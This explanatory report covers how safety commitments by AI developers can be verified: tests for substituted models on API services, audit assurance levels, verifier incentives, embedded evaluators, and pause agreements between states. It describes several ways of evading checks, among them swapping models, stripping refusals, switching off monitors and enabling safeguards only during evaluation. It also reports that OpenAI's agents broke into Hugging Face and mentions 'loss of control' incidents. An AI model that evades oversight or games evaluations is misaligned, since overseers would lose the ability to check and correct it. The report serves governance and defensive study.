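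Added instructions are an even bigger problem. Parikh cites a study in which the instructions made the test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly reject honest models 67% of the time, and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) 53% of the time. Error rates like these would also weaken deterrence, as in the inspection game.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for legitimate differences in settings. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own computer and scores each of the provider's answers by how surprising it would be if that model had written it. An unusual setting tends to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers whose scores stand out. The test therefore corrects for the shared shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

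The company tried the test on 26 services that it classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. To measure detection, it mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from the claimed model. When a tenth of 200 answers came from a substitute, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and the median detection rate was 99%. The two older tests detected nothing in the comparable trials once the company had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. But *API-TAIL*'s test almost completely missed one close relative of the claimed model, even when that relative supplied a quarter of the answers.

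Given the inspection game's gain of 2 and fine of 18, a verifier with a 99% detection rate and a 6.9% false-alarm rate would have to inspect about 11% of deployments.

### What the tests found on live services

Parikh asked models everyday questions such as "Name a sound" and recorded how often each model gave each one-word answer. Forty answers identified the right model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. He then spent $7.20 checking 96 live services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to companies hosting AI models.

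Of these services, 92 matched the model they were advertised as. One appeared to be the right model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained. The last was advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4. Some replies also identified the model as Gemma 4, and the number of tokens billed matched how Gemma divides text into tokens. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Within a week the service had disappeared from OpenRouter.

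Unofficial resellers look much worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied firms that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Of 24 services from three such firms, 11 failed an identity test. A pass applied only to the test period, since the reseller could change the model later. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high.

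These tests can reveal that a provider has replaced the whole model, but they are less suited to detecting that someone has altered it. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that most of them record each model in only one configuration. An authorised variant may then resemble some other model, while a modified derivative of the claimed model still resembles the original. A model retrained to drop its refusals could be such a derivative, and it is probably the one a safety verifier would most want to find.

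Customers also cannot see all the instructions a model receives. When Parikh sent a one-line question to xAI's Grok 4.7, he was billed for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for an older OpenAI model. Most of the 1,247 tokens were fixed text that either xAI or OpenRouter had added. Five other models could give the current date although the bill showed no added text, which suggests that some instructions are not billed. A safety instruction could therefore be removed without changing the bill.

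A verifier can check a refusal rule more directly by testing the refusals, as Kilo did with Fable 5. This works even if the verifier doesn't know which model is running.

### How much an audit can rule out

Auditors with access to a company's records and staff can look for removals of safety constraints that customers can't see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that even an accurate audit of one system may give a misleading picture of the company. The auditor may have examined the best-behaved of many versions, or the company may have changed a filter, a monitoring threshold or the available tools since the audit. They propose four levels of assurance and roughly estimate their cost.

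| Level | Length and cost | Removals it should reveal | Removals it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Basic failures of safeguards in the audited system | Anything the company conceals, and removals in other systems |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | A deployed model that differs from the audited one, and careless lapses in the areas examined | Removals in unsampled or undisclosed systems, and long-running concealment |
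| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs, and changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Evasion that the designers did not foresee, and unknown flaws in cryptography |

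How well an audit can detect internal use before release depends on its level. A level 1 auditor examines one system and takes most of the company's statements on trust, so it could easily miss an unconstrained copy that staff use for research. A level 3 audit covers all the company's activities, and the auditor can see how the company uses its computing power. Embedded evaluators would have some of this access.

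Level 4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", combines attestation with unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers. It is meant to satisfy a party, such as a rival government, that expects the company to cheat whenever it can.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected that level 2 would be by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

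They also want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. This would work only for changes that somebody notices, so it depends on continuous monitoring of the settings that change fastest. The table's entries are informed expectations about each level, not results of trials in which auditors searched for known removals.

### Verification between states

Governments that agreed to limit AI would need to check each other as well as their own companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides this into two tasks. The first is confirming that each side has described its large uses of AI chips truthfully and followed the rules in them, and the second is making sure that there are no undeclared uses. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of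 which could eventually provide evidence of compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chips run | Serious security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Use measurements such as power consumption to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and the need for separate trusted computers |
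| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Let each state gather its own evidence | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

A rule might require developers to test a model for help with weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. The full set of layers could reveal that a state had skipped the test, deployed a different model or trained one in secret. For an agreement on pacing, the layers could reveal a large training run that broke the limit.

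The verification system that Baker and colleagues describe covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. It would not cover a developer that dropped a refusal rule for a single customer or ran an unconstrained model on a few machines. Large-scale internal use would be covered, even if the developer never released the model.

Combining the layers could greatly increase the chance of exposing a violation. For illustration, if each of the three layers that rely on people had a 30% chance of exposing one, all three together would have a 66% chance. This assumes that they fail independently, which may be optimistic, because staff who are afraid to report a violation may also lie about it in an interview. These three layers need little preparation. However, Baker and colleagues think that developers will probably still be able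 to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not yet exist.

### When the weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A verifier can confirm which file the developer released and test services that offer the model to the public, but it can't inspect private copies it doesn't know about. Attestation helps only customers who require it, and someone who wants a model without its safety constraints has no reason to ask for it.

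A developer therefore cannot keep a promise to preserve refusal rules in a model once it has released the weights. A verifier can still check what happened before the release, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised or withheld the weights when the results were bad. Theft of the weights has a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues warn that safeguards on a company's public service may become irrelevant if someone steals the model behind it.

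Public weights make some verification easier. The tests in *API-TAIL* and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders usually have only if the developer has released it. Parikh's method doesn't need the weights, but for a closed model the reference answers have to come from the developer's service or a partner's. Comparing later answers with these can show that the model has changed since the first sample, but not whether that sample came from the model an auditor approved. So the best outside tests are available for the models whose constraints are easiest to remove, while closed models depend more on attestation and on auditors with inside access.

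### Detection rates measured so far

A blind trial on real deployments would measure how well a verifier can detect removals. An independent team would remove constraints from some systems and leave others intact, and verifiers would try to identify which were which. The share of removals they found would be $d$, and the share of intact systems they wrongly reported would be the false-alarm rate. The trial would have to include removals that the deployer tried to hide, since a trial that used only the official test would not have caught Volkswagen's cars.

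By late 2026, researchers had come closest to answering this question for swapped models. *API-TAIL* measured false alarms on live services, but the company had assembled the substituted mixtures itself. In a small blind test, Parikh's method identified all ten models on another host, but nobody had tried to disguise them. His audit of 96 services involved real deployments, but nobody knows how many of them had swapped their models, so the one confirmed case doesn't give a detection rate.

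There is much less evidence about the other removals. Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of attestation and argued from its design that it is secure, but they reported no attempts to defeat it. Brundage and colleagues call for pilots of the higher assurance levels, and Baker and colleagues want specialists to attack their proposed devices before governments rely on them. None of these studies measures how often an outsider would notice that a developer had switched off a monitor during training, loosened a classifier for one customer or used an unconstrained model internally, so a regulator that sets fines for such removals still has to guess $d$.

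## Will the verifier look and report what it finds?

A verifier that could detect every removal would still deter nobody if it skipped the inspection or kept quiet about the result. Let $h$ be the chance that the verifier reports a removal it has found. The condition for a binding constraint in the inspection game then becomes

$$q\,d\,h\,(g+F) \ge g$$

With the earlier gain of 2, fine of 18 and detection probability of 0.5, a verifier that reports everything it finds has to inspect 20% of deployments to deter deployers from removing safety constraints. One that reports half of what it finds has to inspect 40%, and one that reports a fifth has to inspect all of them. If it reports less than a fifth, no inspection rate is enough.

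### Why a verifier might keep quiet

Thorough inspection takes a lot of work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated and had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

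A verifier may also depend on the firm it inspects. Suppose it has $n$ equally valuable clients, and any client drops it after an unfavourable report. Someone else repeats a share $b$ of its inspections, and if this exposes a false report, the verifier loses every client. An honest report then costs it one client for certain, while a false one costs it all $n$ with probability $b$. Honesty is the better choice when

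$$b\,n \ge 1$$

If someone repeats 20% of the inspections, the verifier needs at least five clients to stay honest. With three clients, someone has to repeat at least a third of the inspections.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so $n$ is small, and it could shrink. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, one measure under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with a single client has an incentive to be honest only if someone repeats every inspection. An unpaid evaluator can face the same problem, because it still needs the company's permission to work.

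Public regulators have other reasons to be lenient. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to impede an industry driving the economy.

### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on how to make verifiers honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The rules looked strict on paper, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report.

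In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in their sample, cost roughly 40,000. They concluded that auditors often didn't take all the required readings.

Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

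1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

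For comparison, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, where 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

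Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues still found an improvement when they compared each auditor's work under the two systems, so the new system didn't just attract more honest auditors. Higher profits probably don't explain the change either. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old average, but doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more.

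The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because plants could offer auditors side payments if there were no back-checks, and auditors could still win clients by being known for leniency if assignment weren't random. With random assignment, auditors no longer lose clients by reporting honestly, so under the inequality above, even occasional back-checks can be enough.

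The reform made auditors report more honestly but didn't stop plants from preparing for them. Under both systems, plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls just for the audit, as Volkswagen's cars did for laboratory tests. An AI deployer that knew when an evaluator would look could likewise turn on its safety constraints just for the evaluation.

### Paying verifiers for what they catch

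Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government should pay private regulators that oversee AI companies. The companies compete in a race like the one in Han and colleagues' work on voluntary agreements. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools, which cost 1. In the main example, a regulator with the tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one without them never does. Companies can see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to develop safely.

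If the government pays every regulator the same amount whatever happens, regulators have no reason to buy the tools. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. Under a "bounty incentive", a regulator receives money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", it always receives money, but the government takes it back if the regulator turns out to have missed a violation. The table shows a regulator's payoffs with the paper's illustrative payment of 1.2.

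| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, with tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, with tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. Once a regulator has bought the tools, the companies behave safely, so the regulator never earns a bounty to recover the cost. A larger bounty doesn't help, because there is still no unsafe company to catch. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing and companies kept developing unsafely, even where the companies would have been better off if they had all been safe.

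A vigilant incentive pays the regulator for deterring violations. In the bottom row, any payment above 1 makes the tools worthwhile. If a regulator without tools still caught violations with probability $p_l$, the payment would have to exceed $1/(1-p_l^2)$, because that regulator would sometimes keep the payment.

Bounties do better when companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. In that case, a bounty above about 1.7 would cover the cost of the tools. A vigilant payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to do so, because the regulator keeps it only 36% of the time. Presumably this is because the regulator has to catch both competing companies. Bounties can also help when a deployer can't see how hard the verifier is looking, as in the inspection game, where letting the verifier keep part of the fine reduced removals.

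The vigilant incentive is weak in the top row, where companies have become safe out of habit. A regulator there earns 1.2 without tools and only 0.2 with them, so some regulators stop investing in tools, and unsafe development can return. A much larger payment would keep more of them investing, but it would also make companies cautious in low-risk markets where Bova and colleagues consider caution wasteful.

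The government also has to find the violations its regulators missed, so Bova and colleagues' scheme needs a capable public monitor as well as private ones. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges did this job.

Users could put similar pressure on a regulator. Suppose enforcement costs the regulator 1, and it gains $w$ in fees or standing when users adopt the systems it has approved. If users trust every approved system, the regulator gets $w$ whether or not it enforces its rules, so it has no reason to enforce them. If they trust none, enforcement earns it nothing. But if users adopt approved systems only when they can see that the regulator enforces its rules, it gets $w-1$ by enforcing and nothing otherwise, so it enforces when $w$ is above 1. Users then have the same effect as the vigilant incentive, provided that they can tell a strict regulator from a lax one.

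### METR at Anthropic

Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it admits the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

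NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the main terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

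These terms are better for METR than those Anthropic had apparently wanted. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. Amodei's public statement may have helped METR, because anyone could compare the final terms with it.

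METR receives no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free tokens and access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research* page.

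METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, was the first test of the publication terms. It examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say all this openly, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

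Verifiers can also publish every version of a review, which makes it harder for a company to get a verdict softened without anyone noticing. METR (2026) did this in an earlier review, from May, of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and explained the differences in an appendix. It also promised a further update if Anthropic's final wording materially affected its opinions.

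Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Another evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend on it financially, and a partner in a project of that size has a lot to lose from a damning report.

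### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will study alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

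The assessors have narrower access than an employee. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls scoped rules of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

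Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

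Under Apollo's publication terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague switched off a monitor for a week, and the logs are incomplete. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but lowers $h$.

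### The dismissed researchers

Much therefore depends on whether employees are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning about the loss of ways to monitor what AI agents think.

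Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI also said it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

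These statements don't settle who is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and it may have good reasons not to discuss them in public. But the dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators, whatever the reason for them, because those who remain can't tell which conversations are safe. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI signed up in November. To reassure its staff, OpenAI could publish a rule that protects anything an employee tells an embedded evaluator, with narrow exceptions written in advance.

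### The White House accord

The companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC notes that nobody had settled who would fund them, how much access they would get or to whom they would report.

A company can therefore comply without giving an evaluator much power. OpenAI described its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments but falls short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. The accord gives companies a reason to have some evaluator, which may help the field grow, but a company can still look for a lenient one.

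State authorities may depend less on the companies' goodwill. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over documents, which an embedded evaluator can't do, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

### How these arrangements compare with Gujarat's

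| | Gujarat's reformed system | Embedded evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Donors and public bodies in METR's case; developers supply access and tokens |
| Who repeats the work | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Mostly nobody, since each evaluator has its own subject |
| What accuracy earns | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation |
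| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The public, after redactions |
| What follows a bad finding | Fines or closure by the regulator | Mainly publicity |

METR's funding is the closest match, because METR's income doesn't depend on pleasing the company it assesses. The biggest difference is who chooses the verifier. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one, because it isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the hardest to answer. A central body could assign evaluators to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and choose among several qualified teams so that no developer could predict which one it would get.

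Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has twelve members, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Not all of them could do METR's job. But drawing at random from just three or four teams would weaken the link between writing a lenient report and being invited back.

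Back-checks are harder to copy. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large difference pointed to a false report. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about such evidence, and a bonus for agreement might only teach each to guess what the other would say. Back-checks are better suited to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day or whether a classifier blocks a fixed set of requests.

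### What would show that a verifier is independent

The usual evidence that a verifier will look and report what it finds is a list of ties it doesn't have. The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard of this kind, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it has large gaps. By his account, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, as when the company offers an evaluator a far better-paid job during the evaluation. He also says donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Nor can the standard remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

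Social ties are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He thinks the standards for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff. Stricter rules would exclude many qualified evaluators, though, because few people with the expertise to evaluate frontier models have no friends or former colleagues at the companies that build them.

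A verifier's track record is more informative than a list of its ties to the companies it checks. Gujarat's auditors had certificates and were subject to rules against close relationships with the plants, yet nearly a third of their readings falsely showed compliance. Readings clustered just below the limit, a warning sign that people could detect without access to the plants. AI evaluations that repeatedly put models just short of a threshold for burdensome requirements would deserve the same suspicion, although there are still too few evaluations for a reliable statistical test.

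It would also help to compare evaluators that depend on a developer to different degrees, such as those that need its approval to publish and those that don't, provided both examined the same system. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

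The most convincing test would be to secretly remove safeguards and see whether the verifier reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever employs the inspector secretly changes the thing under inspection. In an AI company, a trusted third party could have a safeguard removed from an isolated copy of a system and then wait for the evaluator's report. If the evaluator reported ten out of ten planted removals, one could be 95% confident that it finds and reports at least 74% of removals like them. The evaluator must not be able to recognise a planted case, because it could report one without harming its relationship with the developer.

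Until someone runs such a test, the best available sign is how developers treat an evaluator after a critical report. METR helped reveal the scale of the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was under intense public pressure to accept outside scrutiny at the time. It would be a stronger sign if a developer renewed an evaluator's access, with the same scope, after the evaluator's report had delayed a profitable release.

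## Will a violation be found in time, at a price the parties accept?

A verifier can find a violation and report it honestly, but too late for the other side to respond effectively. The response window is the time in which the other side can still respond to a violation before the violator has secured its advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stopped pacing when a rival could hide its progress for long enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a similar problem between two countries that agree to pause frontier AI, and adds the cost of monitoring.

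### Pausing or breaking out

In Gan's example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would catch up in 12 months. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's advances, and there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

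A joint pause can last longer and removes more risk. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a 12-month joint pause and 7% after a 24-month one. These figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish developing the technology also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

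Either country may secretly keep developing during the pause. In the example, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control another 4, which they expect to share equally if both pause or both race. Running a development programme subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risks are lower than in the simulations, at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

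| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout: it advances while the other pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both race and get 1.0.

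### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Suppose that monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of $m$ findings a month, and that the response window is $w$ months. A violator then escapes discovery throughout the window with probability $e^{-mw}$. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the violator gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying is at least as good as breaking out when

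$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

The second bound comes from the price. Each country pays $27m$ for monitoring when it joins, and it will join only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as the race it would otherwise face:

$$2.5 - 27m \ge 1.0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{1.5}{27} \approx 0.0556$$

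With a 12-month window, monitoring must produce 0.0319 findings a month to deter a breakout, and both countries would pay for that rate. At 6.89 months, the rate needed for deterrence equals the highest rate they would pay for. With any shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth.

At 0.0319 findings a month, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and the chance of one within the window is only about 32%. That is enough to deter a breakout, which gains the violator 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so it isn't worthwhile even when it is twice as likely to succeed as to fail.

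Monitoring that is enough to deter a breakout may not stop one. A government that broke out anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than the example assumes, would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.192 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. If both countries spent that entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 51% of the time. The agreement therefore protects a country only if that country is roughly right about its rival's priorities.

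### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Both countries stop training stronger models during the pause but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles only once a year, because extra computing has diminishing returns. A secret programme that starts in month 24 has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but four times the research capacity. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this stored-up ability to raise capabilities quickly an "overhang".

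| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The chance of discovery needed for deterrence stays at 32%, but inspectors have less and less time to achieve it. This window falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the countries can no longer sustain the agreement on these terms. By month 24, cooperation is worth less than the 1.0 that each country would get from racing.

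| Terms | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| A country needs one month to restart after a finding | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

In the half-price case, the agreement doesn't fail at month 31.8, because by then the scheduled end of the pause is so near that a breakout couldn't succeed in time, and the game no longer applies. At double the price, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day.

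Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. In the example, it reduces the risk of a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, so cooperation is worth 2.6 and a window of 5.4 months is enough. The advantage disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. That could happen because a verifier would have to tell safety research from capability research on the same chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, but says current techniques can't reliably verify a model's inner workings.

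Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which may be too fast. That is a fourfold increase each year, whereas Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's stock of computing hardware at about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI seems to measure the stock by its dollar value, so actual capacity has probably grown faster. An agreement could also limit growth directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification, and two of them include caps on chip production.

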